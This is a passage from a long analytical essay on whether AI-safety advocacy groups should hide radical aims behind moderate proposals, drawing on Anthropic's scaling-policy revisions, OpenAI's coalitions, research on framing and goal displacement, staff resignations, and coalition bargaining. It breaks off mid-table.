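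OpenAI kept its access to legislators. It dropped the ballot measure and took part in negotiations over a chatbot law that Newsom signed in September (Forlini, 2026, *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*). Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon took part too. The law makes companies liable if they fail to take reasonable measures against several kinds of harm to users. OpenAI (2026) told the governor that it "strongly supports" the bill. The exposure may have weakened OpenAI's bargaining position on liability, but so may the lawsuits from bereaved families. Legislators regulating chatbots were always going to talk to the company that makes the best-known one, a protection that a small nonprofit caught doing the same thing would not have had.

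### What Anthropic promised about pausing

The main complaint against Anthropic is that it promised more caution than it was prepared to deliver, which is almost the reverse of moderation. In its first responsible scaling policy, in September 2023, the company wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, also describes the original policy as a commitment to pause.

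Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed it to loosen its rules in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. A footnote in the October 2024 version added a broader exception. If another developer passed a dangerous threshold without comparable safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, and would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

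On 24 February 2026 Anthropic removed its commitment to pause. It argued that if one developer stopped while others carried on without strong safeguards, the result could be "a world that is less safe", according to Shapero (2026), in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates recommendations for the whole industry from the company's own safety roadmap. This is closer to an open compromise, because readers can compare what Anthropic thinks everyone should do with what it plans to do alone. The company had revised the policy four more times by *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July.

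Anthropic announced this itself. The best evidence of the aims behind the old policy is *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a long personal account published the same day by Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting. He had helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023 with METR, the testing group then called ARC Evals. His goals were to push companies to work harder on safety, to try out practices that regulators could later adopt, and to build agreement about the risks. A substantial voluntary pause was "not a core goal". He admitted that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was binding itself to stop, and wrote that "Anthropic is responsible for that".

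After Anthropic changed its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2026, Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many informed outsiders thought the company had broken its word, and that some now considered any AI company's safety commitments worthless. A 2025 forum post, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, had made a similar complaint about the company. Nobody has measured how far this loss of trust spread, or whether it reached customers or legislators.

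### Concealment, a change of mind or a misreading

Karnofsky gives good reasons to see this as a change of mind. Under the old policy, he expected the next levels to require protection against state-backed hackers, and Anthropic's leaders thought their models might well reach those levels within two years. He saw no way to be ready in time without something like a pause, possibly for years. He had also imagined that tests would show when a model became dangerous. But Anthropic turned on stronger protections in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk was low, and nine months later it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that stopped on such evidence might seem to be raising a false alarm. He says if he had known people would treat the first version as sacred, he would have pushed for a much less ambitious one.

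The claim that people misread the policy is weaker. Karnofsky points out that Anthropic could always revise it, and that METR's original post in 2023 had suggested an escape clause for a developer whose rivals were racing ahead. But METR said the developer should first exhaust other ways of preventing the danger, then tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe. Anthropic didn't invoke anything like that in February. It changed the rule before the rule could force a pause, and Karnofsky says he didn't think the catastrophic risk from current systems was high. Someone who read the 2023 policy and expected a pause had understood its words correctly but overlooked how easily the company could change them.

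Rob Bensinger of MIRI, whose wider criticism of Anthropic had started the argument with Alexander and Shlegeris, accused the company of "lying to the public about their RSP being a binding commitment", but cited no document to support this. To show that Anthropic lied, he would need evidence that its leaders didn't intend to keep the commitment when they made it. Karnofsky's private view in 2023 isn't such evidence, because he didn't join the company full-time until January 2025. However, he also says that he had been pushing for the change for about a year. During that year, he was the person working most closely on the policy and thought a unilateral pause was a bad idea, while Anthropic still publicly promised one. Companies rarely announce internal debates, and Karnofsky had discussed his general approach in interviews, but Anthropic knew that people were relying on the promise and let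 them continue.

Anthropic's statements about the frontier of AI look more like moderation. In March 2023, it wrote in *Core Views on AI Safety* that it did not wish to "advance the rate of AI capabilities progress" and that it had held back the first version of its model Claude in 2022. A month later, TechCrunch reported that the company had told investors it planned to build a model ten times more capable than the strongest then available, and that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 might be too far ahead for anyone to catch. In March 2024, it released Claude 3 Opus, which by its own figures beat OpenAI's GPT-4 on common benchmarks.

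The two documents don't flatly contradict each other. Anthropic also argued in *Core Views* that safety researchers need to work on the most capable models, and it stated a wish about the pace of progress rather than a promise. But someone worried about a race who read *Core Views* would have formed a different idea of the company's ambitions than an investor who read the pitch. Bensinger says Anthropic misled the investors by telling them that it would not accelerate progress. Some early backers may have heard that in conversation, but the 2023 pitch contained the opposite message.

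### What experiments show about exposure

Researchers have tested some of these reactions in experiments. Pfau, Haigh and colleagues (2007), in *The Influence of Corporate Front-Group Stealth Campaigns*, showed people messages from corporate front groups. While the sponsor stayed hidden, the messages shifted opinion on the issue towards the company's side and improved people's view of the front group. When the researchers revealed the sponsor, those gains disappeared and people thought worse of the company than before. Warning people in advance also protected them from the messages' influence.

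This matches what happened to OpenAI's coalition, including the departure of members. The experiment is less informative about a nonprofit that hides a stronger aim. A company behind a front group usually stands to make money, whereas people may forgive an advocate who hid a larger public purpose, or may fear that purpose more than greed. In the experiment, everyone who had seen the messages also learned who the sponsor was, but most people who see a real campaign never read the exposé.

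In *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?*, Jordan, Sommers and colleagues (2017) explain why exposure can hurt more than the hidden conduct itself would have. They found that when someone condemns a misdeed, listeners infer that the speaker doesn't commit it, and find this more convincing than a direct claim of good behaviour. People therefore judged a hypocrite more harshly than someone who committed the same misdeed without condemning it, and even more harshly than someone who lied about it outright. The penalty vanished when the hypocrite had admitted to the misdeed while condemning it. Admitting to an unrelated fault didn't help.

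The participants judged individuals and everyday wrongs, so applying the findings to organizations goes beyond the evidence. If they do carry over, Anthropic shouldn't be judged harshly for warning about a technology it builds, since it does both openly. It should be judged more harshly over the promise to pause, which people took as a sign of how it would behave. An advocacy group that compromises openly resembles the person who admitted the fault, while a group that criticizes extreme proposals but privately favours one resembles the ordinary hypocrite.

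The damage may also spread to groups that hid nothing. In survey experiments for *Poisoning the Well* (2023), the sociologists Edward Walker and Andrew Le found that people who learned an advocacy group was a front for a hidden sponsor trusted advocacy groups in general less. A think tank that hid its aim would therefore risk public trust in other groups as well as in itself.

### Why some exposures cost so much more

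The size of a secret explains little about how much harm its disclosure does. As a presidential candidate, Obama hid his real view on one of the most disputed questions in the country, and the disclosure did him almost no harm. OpenAI lost allies within days over the concealed name of a sponsor.

It matters more whether the people who learn the truth can still act on it. By the time Gruber's remarks spread, the health law was more than four years old and millions of people had insurance through it. Repealing it required votes in Congress that its opponents didn't have. In Dover the policy was new, and the judge ruling on it was legally required to consider its purpose. An AI group that hides its support for a halt would be safer if its view came out after its bill had passed than while a committee was still considering it, though its next bill would still need votes from people who knew what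 it had hidden.

The reaction of a group's own side matters too. Supporters easily forgive a concealed aim they share, and some may even admire the tactic. Gay rights groups, for example, had no reason to punish Obama for privately agreeing with them. The children's groups, however, had lent OpenAI their reputations and found they had helped a company they distrusted. An AI safety organization's donors and staff who also want a halt would probably forgive its silence, but a business group or religious organization that had joined its campaign for audits might leave.

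When a concealed aim comes out, the tone in which it was stated can add to the damage. If Gruber had said only that legislators draft bills with the budget office in mind, few people would have watched the video. The Wedge plan was damaging partly because it was written for donors, in the sweeping language they like. An organization that moderates will usually have explained its real aim to somebody, and those explanations tend to be more candid and less careful than its public statements.

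### The cases nobody sees

All of these cases came to light, so they are a poor guide to how often concealment fails. Suppose 100 groups hide an aim and ten are caught. The other 90 will probably look to outsiders like groups that sincerely wanted something modest. Someone who collects known examples will therefore find ten failures and no successes, and may conclude that concealment never works.

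The bias is even stronger than that, because writers remember the exposures that had dramatic results. A leaked memo that no journalist reports doesn't become a case study. In two of the cases above, the concealment succeeded before it was exposed. Congress passed the health law, and Obama won two elections. Governments can keep such secrets for a long time. The CIA began funding the Congress for Cultural Freedom, an international organization of anti-communist intellectuals, in 1950, and the public found out only in 1966 and 1967. Historians know the secret was kept for that long only because it eventually came out.

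Case studies can help estimate how much a group loses when its hidden aim comes out, but they provide almost no evidence of how likely that is. Suppose a group gains 1 if its aim stays hidden and suffers a net loss of 4 if it comes out. Concealment then has a positive expected value as long as the chance of exposure is below 20%. A 5% chance each year adds up to 14% over three years, 40% over ten and 64% over twenty. On these invented figures, a group that expects superintelligence within three years has more reason to hide its aim than one planning a twenty-year campaign, which is uncomfortable because many people in the field expect to have very little time.

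The calculation counts only the group's own gains and losses, and leaves out the people it misleads and the honest groups that lose trust.

The yearly chance of exposure is probably higher in AI than in the older cases. The field is small, its members have argued in public on forums for two decades, and lawsuits between AI companies have made private messages public, including a 2016 email about how open OpenAI meant to be. People also have reasons to look. In April 2026, Nathan Calvin of Encode received an odd request for comment from a reporter he couldn't trace. He passed it to Tyler Johnston, who concluded in Model Republic's *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* that the site was AI-generated and had links to a political firm working for the AI industry's super PAC. Both men run or advise groups that OpenAI had subpoenaed, so they were unusually alert. Searching has also become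 easier. Weinstein needed months to work through Gruber's talks, whereas Shlegeris could ask ChatGPT to search Cotra's writings.

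## What moderation does to recruitment and to the organization itself

A group's public message reaches potential recruits as well as the lawmakers it hopes to persuade. Suppose a think tank wants a worldwide halt to AI development but campaigns only for audits. Most of its applicants will want audits. The leaders can mention the halt in interviews, which means trusting strangers with a secret, or they can wait. If they wait, the new staff plan their work around audits, win promotions and help choose the next recruits. Ten years later, most of the staff may think a halt is a terrible idea. Audits will then have become the organization's real goal, even though nobody has changed their mind.

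### Widening the appeal

Sociologists use the word "frame" for the way a movement presents a problem, who is to blame and what people should do about it. Snow, Rochford and colleagues (1986), in *Frame Alignment Processes, Micromobilization, and Movement Participation*, drew on fieldwork with two religious movements, the peace movement and several neighbourhood movements. They described four ways in which organizers bring their frame closer to what possible recruits already believe. Each has an easy parallel in AI:

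- Bridging connects a group with people who already agree with it, such as voters who want a pause but have never heard of PauseAI.
- Amplification stresses a value that people already hold, such as the belief that companies should test products before selling them.
- Extension adds issues that matter to possible recruits but are not the group's main concern, such as copyright for artists.
- Transformation persuades people to see the subject differently, for example as a threat to human survival.

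Extension is the closest of these to campaigning on a proxy issue. *Framing Processes and Social Movements* (Benford and Snow, 2000) reports that studies of it found more quarrels inside movements over ideological "purity", efficiency and "turf". Members can also extend a frame themselves, and the movement can become unstable if its leaders dislike the result, as Sarah Babb's history of the American labour movement between 1866 and 1886 shows. An AI group that recruited thousands of artists over copyright might find them opposing a bill its founders would gladly accept, such as one that traded weaker copyright rules for stricter safety tests.

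A wide appeal still has advantages. Jürgen Gerhards and Dieter Rucht, who studied West German protest campaigns, suggested that a frame covering more problems can mobilize more kinds of people, as long as the problems plausibly belong together. Most people find extinction from AI abstract, technical and distant, and Ketelaars (2016), in *What strikes the responsive chord*, found that frames with these qualities resonated less with protesters than frames about everyday life.

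A blunt message can also discourage the people who spread it. Benford found that when anti-nuclear-weapons activists stressed how severe and urgent the danger was, they felt less able to do anything about it. They compensated for this by talking about duty. A group that tells recruits everyone may die within a few years could have trouble keeping them for the same reason.

Framing researchers have identified these risks but have not measured them well. Benford and Snow expected a frame to lose force when a group's claims contradict its actions, but acknowledged that little research had tested this. Benford (1997) had already complained that the field needed more systematic studies.

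### Size against agreement

In an invented example of the tradeoff, a group that wants a halt could recruit 100 people with a mild message, 20 of whom also want a halt, or 40 people with a blunt message, 32 of whom do. When the group's aim later becomes known, half of the recruits who don't share it leave. The example applies the same rate to both messages, although the eight dissenters recruited by the blunt message knew the aim when they joined and might all stay.

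| Message | Recruits | Share the aim | Members after the departures | Share the aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 100 | 20 (20%) | 60 | 20 (33%) |
| Blunt | 40 | 32 (80%) | 36 | 32 (89%) |

The mild group is still much larger, but members who don't want a halt outnumber those who do by two to one. The founders' view would win a vote only if more than 60 of the 80 dissenters left, which would shrink the group to fewer than 40 members.

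Most think tanks don't hold such votes, and a board can overrule its staff. But a director who announces a campaign for a halt needs staff to write briefings and meet senators. If 40 of the 60 employees think the campaign is a mistake, they can work slowly, resign or call a journalist.

The example depends heavily on whom the mild message attracts. It assumes that 12 people who want a halt would join the blunt group but not the mild one, perhaps because they think audits are pointless. If all 32 people who want a halt joined the mild group, they would make up just under half of its 66 members.

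It also assumes that nobody changes their mind after joining. If 14 of the 80 came to want a halt before the aim was revealed, supporters would make up 34 of the remaining 67 members. The former PauseAI organizer who compared recruits to people giving up meat was counting on this kind of conversion. It had no chance to happen with the artists PauseAI approached over copyright, because they never responded.

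### From global poverty to AI

Effective altruism has more experience than any AI group of recruiting people for one cause and then interesting them in another. In the early 2010s it was best known for urging people to give to charities that help the world's poorest. Many of its leaders came to think that AI and other threats to humanity's long-term future mattered more, and critics called this a bait and switch. In 2015 the journalist Dylan Matthews, who supported the movement's work on poverty, complained in Vox after attending one of its conferences that it was turning towards preventing an AI apocalypse. In 2018 the Centre for Effective Altruism published an introductory handbook that covered AI far more than any other cause. After complaints, the Centre listed this imbalance among its mistakes.

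Defenders reply that the movement's work on poverty was never just a way to draw people into AI work. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to effective altruists, estimated that about 44% of the movement's money went to global health in 2019 and about 10% to AI. Scott Alexander argued in 2022 that someone can accept the movement's basic claim, that people should give more and choose charities carefully, and reject everything it says about AI. These are good answers to the charge that leaders didn't care about poverty, but they don't address the complaint of a student who joined a group to discuss malaria and found that its organizers most admired people who went into AI.

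Survey data suggest that many members did change their minds. In the 2019 survey of effective altruists by Rethink Priorities, a research organization, 42% of respondents said they had changed their main cause since joining. Most of these had moved away from global poverty, and most had moved towards the long-term future, a category that includes AI. This second group made up more than a fifth of all respondents, which is more than the 14 in 80 (17.5%) that the invented mild group needed.

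However, the survey missed most of the people who had left in disgust, which makes conversion look more common than it was. Support for the long-term future was also higher among more committed members, perhaps because involvement persuaded them, or because people who disagreed left before they could gain any influence. The movement had also published its reasons for worrying about AI, so members could read them and argue back. The survey therefore offers some support for starting with a familiar cause and then arguing openly for another, but little evidence about how recruits react when they discover an aim that their leaders had hidden.

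### Whether safety recruits strengthen the labs

Some critics make the more serious complaint that people who join because they fear AI end up helping to build it. In a 2023 forum discussion, one participant listed what people trying to reduce extinction risk had achieved so far: helping to create OpenAI and Anthropic, and developing the training from human feedback that made chatbots useful. The participant wasn't sure whether this was good or bad on balance, and was more worried that earnest young people were following high-status figures without being able to judge the plan. The participant had once spent years recruiting for a secret research programme without knowing enough to say whether it was any good.

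Another participant thought OpenAI had made a trade with effective altruism that gained it talented recruits and a reputation for responsibility. Open Philanthropy had granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Karnofsky had joined OpenAI's board.

In 2024, Raymond Arnold, who helps run LessWrong, urged 80,000 Hours to stop advertising jobs at OpenAI. 80,000 Hours replied that it had narrowed its listings to roles in safety and security, where it thought a careful person could still do a lot of good. Someone in such a role may catch a dangerous flaw, but may also make the company more attractive to customers and to other researchers worried about AI safety.

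An organization's message affects which jobs its recruits consider. Someone who hears that AI needs careful people will naturally apply to an AI company, but probably won't after hearing that nobody should build superintelligence. If the people giving the first message privately believed the second, their moderation would supply staff to the companies they wanted to stop. But many of them sincerely think that safety researchers do more good inside those companies. Nobody seems to have counted how many recruits went on to work on safety and how many on making models more capable.

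### Openness "for recruitment purposes"

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit that would encourage its researchers to publish their work. Within a month Ilya Sutskever, one of its founders, wrote to Elon Musk that it would make sense for the organization to become less open as it got closer to building AI. He added that sharing everything was still "the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term for recruitment purposes", and Musk replied "Yup".

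OpenAI published the email in March 2024 in response to Musk's lawsuit. The main text of OpenAI (2024) quotes Sutskever's advice about becoming less open but leaves out the words about recruitment that immediately follow. VentureBeat quoted those words from the accompanying copies of the emails.

The email is unusually direct evidence that an AI organization's leaders valued a public stance partly for the people it would attract. But OpenAI was keeping quiet about a later change of practice rather than a stronger demand, so this isn't quite a case of moderation. Sutskever may also have thought that sharing research was good for science, so the email doesn't prove that openness was only a way to recruit. In March 2023, he told The Verge that OpenAI had been wrong to share its research so freely. That sounded like a change of mind, but he had already expected seven years earlier that the company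 would become less open.

Recruits pay attention to how an organization is structured. Miles Brundage, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, wrote in 2019 that its nonprofit status was part of what had attracted him. He worried when it created a for-profit arm, but the safeguards and the number of colleagues who had raised the same concern reassured him. He left in October 2024, amid reports that OpenAI wanted to restructure as a for-profit company. He said he wanted more independence and freedom to publish, so the restructuring may not have been his reason.

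### When the means becomes the goal

Sociologists studied how organizations lose sight of their aims long before anyone studied frames. In 1911 Robert Michels argued that officials of Germany's formally revolutionary Social Democratic Party had become cautious because their income and status depended on the party's survival. Robert Merton later used "displacement of goals" to describe how officials come to treat a rule as an end in itself. In the 1950s Sheldon Messinger described the Townsend movement, which had campaigned for generous old-age pensions in the 1930s. After Congress created Social Security, the movement lost supporters, and its leaders kept it going by holding social events and selling health products.

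A group that moderates is especially exposed to goal displacement, because all its daily incentives favour the stated aim. Its donors renew their grants because it helped pass an audit bill. Its staff become experts on audits, and that expertise would be much less useful in a campaign for a halt. The aim it actually holds has no budget or deadlines, and nobody can be praised in public for advancing it. Funders can also influence a group's aims directly. Benford and Snow cite research finding that the civil rights movement settled on a frame of equal rights partly because of who controlled the money.

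Mayer Zald and Roberta Ash argued in 1966 that such changes were common but not inevitable. They expected organizations with demanding entry requirements to resist them better. A blunt message works a little like an entry requirement, since it puts off people who would later want to settle for less. If the founders are wrong about the halt, though, it would be better for their staff to talk them out of it.

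OpenAI is the most-discussed possible example in AI. In 2023 it promised a fifth of its computing power to a team that would work to prevent AI from disempowering or killing humanity. Tech Brew, citing a New Yorker investigation, reports that the team got only 1–2% and that insiders no longer think the company's charter guides its behaviour. Altman told the magazine that his "vibes don't match a lot of the traditional AI-safety stuff" but that OpenAI would still run safety projects.

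Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2024) that the company's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what researchers could publish about AI's risks. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. These accounts fit goal displacement, but commercial pressure explains most of them, since OpenAI needed billions of dollars and then had to satisfy its investors. An advocacy group funded by grants faces less commercial pressure.

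### Staff who left in 2026

Several people left AI companies in 2026 after deciding that their employers were not careful enough. Staff disappointed by a think tank that secretly wanted to halt AI development would have the opposite complaint, that it was more radical than they had thought. The departures can show how strongly employees care about an organization's mission, but not how many would leave a group that had understated its aims.

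Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports him saying that OpenAI staff had not deeply absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic staff understood it well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they thought no rival would be as responsible.

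Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months. He told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that he had left two months before his shares would have vested, and that he had not seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead. He feared that it would have to cut corners later. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but he had given up his unvested Anthropic shares, so his warning is hard to dismiss as self-interested. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, notes that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, not fake.

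Two Anthropic employees then agreed with much of what he had said. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Anthropic did not comment at first, but a spokesperson later said that the company had spoken openly for years about the promise and dangers of AI, and that it built strong protections into its models, according to ContentGrip's *One resignation, 115 million views, and a Senate briefing* (2026).

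Coxon's case is poor evidence that Anthropic had recruited people by hiding its fears, because he objected to a strategy that the company defends in public. Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’* reported Mrinank Sharma's earlier departure, but Sharma said he was proud of his work there and worried about several crises besides AI.

Resignations like these could still change a company's priorities. Suppose 60 of its 100 researchers put safety before speed, and 20 of those 60 resign in protest. The share who put safety first falls from 60% to 50%, although nobody has changed their mind. Marks's remark suggests this had not happened among Anthropic's senior staff. Many worried employees also stay and speak up. Nolan reports that more than 1,300 people at frontier AI companies signed a letter in July calling for tools to slow automated AI development.

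David Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for 12 launches, so he knew more than most people about how the company's public assurances compared with its practice. He resigned after three and a half years. In an essay for The Atlantic on 3 October, he wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough", according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He mainly criticized OpenAI's "iterative deployment", which means releasing a system, looking for problems and then improving its protections. In a passage quoted by Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he argued that this guarantees periodic failures, and that the failures grow as systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures.

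Robinson complained that OpenAI's policy of iterative deployment and its pace of launches left too little room for the care the company said it took. He was not exposing a secret aim, since iterative deployment has been OpenAI's stated policy for years. Someone can accept an organization's mission when they join and take years to decide that its habits make that mission impossible.

OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. They had not chosen to leave, so their case is more about who decides what a mission requires than about losing faith in it. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both sides. OpenAI said that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak said that OpenAI had objected to how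 he communicated with METR, which it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni believed they were fired for putting safety before OpenAI's near-term corporate interests.

OpenAI gave no further details, so outsiders can't tell whether it fired the researchers for taking its stated commitments seriously, as their account implies, or for breaking rules that a company with dangerous secrets needs, as OpenAI's account implies. Either way, the dismissals may affect the staff who remain. In their letter to OpenAI's safety committees, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), the three feared that former colleagues had become "afraid to speak". An organization will find it harder to notice that its goals have changed if its staff are afraid to disagree.

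## What moderation does to coalitions

An organization that understates its aims can lose partners as well as staff. A think tank that wants a worldwide halt to AI development has few natural supporters in any legislature, so it needs help from parents' groups, unions, churches and others who may never have thought about extinction. These groups are easier to approach with a mild stated aim, but they then join without knowing which parts of a bill the think tank will defend when legislators start cutting it.

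### Agreeing on a measure for different reasons

Allies don't need to have the same reasons for supporting a policy. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (Sunstein 1995) describes how people in a legal dispute can agree on the result and on a narrow explanation for it without settling fundamental principles. If an abstract idea divides them, they look for something more specific they can agree on. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (Sunstein 2007) also discusses agreements on abstract phrases. The people who write a constitution may all support "freedom of speech" but disagree about which speech it covers. Judges can work that out over the following century, but a committee drafting an AI bill has to decide within weeks what its words mean.

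Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, applied Sunstein's idea to AI. They hoped that researchers worried about present harms and researchers worried about much more advanced systems could back the same policies. For example, both might want scientists to publish AI research more carefully, one side because criminals could misuse it now and the other because of what later systems could do. Stix and Maas feared that if the two sides quarrelled in public, policymakers would treat them as rival interest groups rather than experts.

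Stix and Maas also saw how such agreements fail. Partners who skip discussing their differences may not know where their agreement ends, so it can collapse without warning. They may also settle too early on one policy when more discussion would have led both to a better one. Stix and Maas call it "worst-of-both-worlds" when partners agree on a phrase such as "responsible AI", because they stop discussing their differences and get no policy in return.

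Some allies never talk to each other. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), the economist Bruce Yandle pointed out that both groups supported laws closing bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobbied for the laws openly, while bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained because the laws shut down their competitors. Regulators were content too, since the rule was easy to administer.

The Baptists could get the law they wanted without learning why the bootleggers liked it. A proposal for strict enforcement against illegal sales would have revealed the reason, since Baptists would presumably welcome it and bootleggers would fight it. When David Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, he was in effect calling it a bootlegger. The partners of a nonprofit that secretly wants a halt would find it just as hard to predict what it will do when the bill changes, even though it isn't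 after money.

### What "safety" means to each partner

Partners in an open alliance know why the others joined. A union can say it wants to protect jobs, an AI safety group can say it fears extinction, and both can ask for the same independent audits. If the alliance is vague, both say they want "safe AI" and neither asks what the other means.

Members of a coalition may mean very different things by "AI safety". In the comments on an article in Transformer, one reader objected to the idea that unemployed people deserved more say in AI safety advocacy, arguing that job losses were a problem of governance and not of safety. A union that had joined an "AI safety" coalition to protect its members' jobs would be surprised to hear this from an ally. Another reader said that newcomers to AI safety organizations who don't share the expectation of doom are "made to feel crazy or ostracized". These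 are individual complaints, but they suggest that some people join under a broad label and later discover a narrower purpose.

Vague words are especially useful to a group that moderates its stated goals, because saying precisely what it wants from a bill might reveal its real aim.

### How a chatbot bill could divide its supporters

Suppose a parents' group and an extinction-risk group both support a bill for "safe chatbots". One part makes companies check users' ages and stop chatbots from encouraging self-harm. The other requires independent tests of powerful models before release, including tests of whether a model can escape human control. The extinction-risk group privately wants a halt and sees the tests as a step towards one. It has told the parents only that it wants chatbots to be safe.

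The first problem comes when the committee's lawyers ask what counts as a chatbot. The parents want the bill to cover small companion apps, which can harm a child even if they run on weak models. Their partner cares most about the largest models, including those a company uses only internally and no child will ever talk to. Covering both would unite the small app makers and the large AI companies against the bill, so the chair will accept only one definition. If the groups had explained their reasons at the start, they could have agreed on two separate bills, or on which definition to give up first. Now they have to negotiate in front of the committee, and each thinks the other is changing the subject.

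Now suppose the bill survives with both parts intact, and a large AI company offers to stop opposing it if the parents agree to drop the tests. The table uses invented values for each outcome.

| Version of the bill | Chance of passing | Value to the parents' group if passed | Value to the extinction-risk group if passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both parts | 40% | 10 | 10 |
| Children's rules only | 90% | 7 | 0 |

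Adjusted for its chance of passing, the whole bill is worth 4 to each group. The deal is worth 6.3 to the parents and nothing to their partner, so the parents do better by accepting it unless the whole bill's chance of passing rises above 63%.

Openness wouldn't change these numbers, but it would let the groups bargain with each other before the company made an offer. The extinction-risk group could offer money and volunteers for the children's rules if the parents promised to reject any bill without the tests. It can't easily ask for that promise while hiding why the tests matter so much to it. The company could also make the opposite offer, accepting the tests if the bill protected it from lawsuits by families. The extinction-risk group would be tempted to agree, and the parents would learn from its choice how much it cared about children.

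Finally, suppose that nobody offers a deal, but a journalist finds an old post in which the extinction-risk group's director calls for a worldwide halt. The bill would still protect children just as well, but the parents now have to wonder which of their partner's suggestions were for the children's benefit, and opponents will call the children a pretext. Some parents may leave, as two members of the OpenAI-funded children's coalition did when they learned who was paying. If the director had explained the aim at the first meeting, the parents might have refused to join, but the group would then have lost its ally at the start rather than in the week of the vote.

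### The superintelligence statement

The broadest open alliance in AI formed around a one-sentence call for a ban on superintelligence, issued on 22 October 2025 by people with little else in common (O'Brien, 2025, *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*). The Future of Life Institute, which organized the statement, lists the signatories in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026). They included the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, five Nobel laureates, two evangelical leaders and an adviser to the pope on AI. Glenn Beck, whose thriller had popularized the cynical version of the Overton window, also signed.

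The statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably. The signatories gave their own reasons in public. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt objected to AI that would "groom our kids" and make huge profits from advertising. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore called superintelligent machines immoral as well as dangerous. The computer scientist Stuart Russell stressed the developers' own warnings about extinction.

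They also disagreed about where AI should eventually go. Bengio spoke of how "to safely advance toward superintelligence", while the actor Stephen Fry saw no need to pursue it. Russell said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", although headlines called it a ban. The wording allows people to sign whether they hope its conditions will be met soon or never.

A law would be harder to agree on. Moore wants companies to develop AI tools "rapidly" to cure diseases, so he might well oppose the general pause that MIRI wants. The bill Sanders announced defines superintelligence more broadly than the statement does, so a signatory could support one and reject the other. The statement shows that people with very different worries will publicly support a strong demand, but signing it didn't require any of them to concede anything to the others.

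The institute also made the public sound more united than its poll showed. Its president, Max Tegmark, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", apparently because only 5% supported current unregulated development. But the other 95% would include people who want ordinary regulation. The closest figure in the poll was 64%, the share who thought superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it was safe and controllable.

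### Parents, artists, unions and neighbours of data centers

The Future of Life Institute has since worked on more immediate harms. In March 2026 it announced a partnership with Florida's state agencies to train crisis counsellors and create a form for reporting harm from AI companions. The institute's call to prohibit superintelligence was public, so its work for families didn't depend on hiding that aim. The same month, conservative, progressive and civil society groups announced shared "pro-human" principles. That label could become as vague as "safety" if the groups never turn it into specific rules.

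Unions and artists have supported AI safety bills too, but politicians can satisfy them separately. In September 2024 Governor Newsom signed two bills that the actors' union SAG-AFTRA had wanted, protecting performers from unauthorized digital copies. Twelve days later he vetoed SB 1047, which the union had also supported. Nothing suggests that the union traded SB 1047 for the other two bills, but it won the ones closest to its members' interests while the extinction-risk groups lost theirs. An AI company could deliberately offer a similar outcome.

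An alliance with opponents of data centers has the same weakness. Someone who fears superintelligence may welcome a pause on new data centers because it would limit the computing power available for training. People living nearby often worry more about electricity bills, water or noise. A company that builds its own power plant and pays for a new water system may satisfy the neighbors and still train the same model. An AI safety group that had talked only about electricity bills would then have no stated reason to keep objecting.

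### What the campaign groups advertised

In the 2026 midterms, campaign groups on both sides of the AI debate paid for advertisements that did not mention AI. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, analysed more than 300 online video campaigns and compared them with official filings.

| Network | Stated aim | Large disclosed donations | Examples of ads that didn't mention AI |
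|---|---|---|---|
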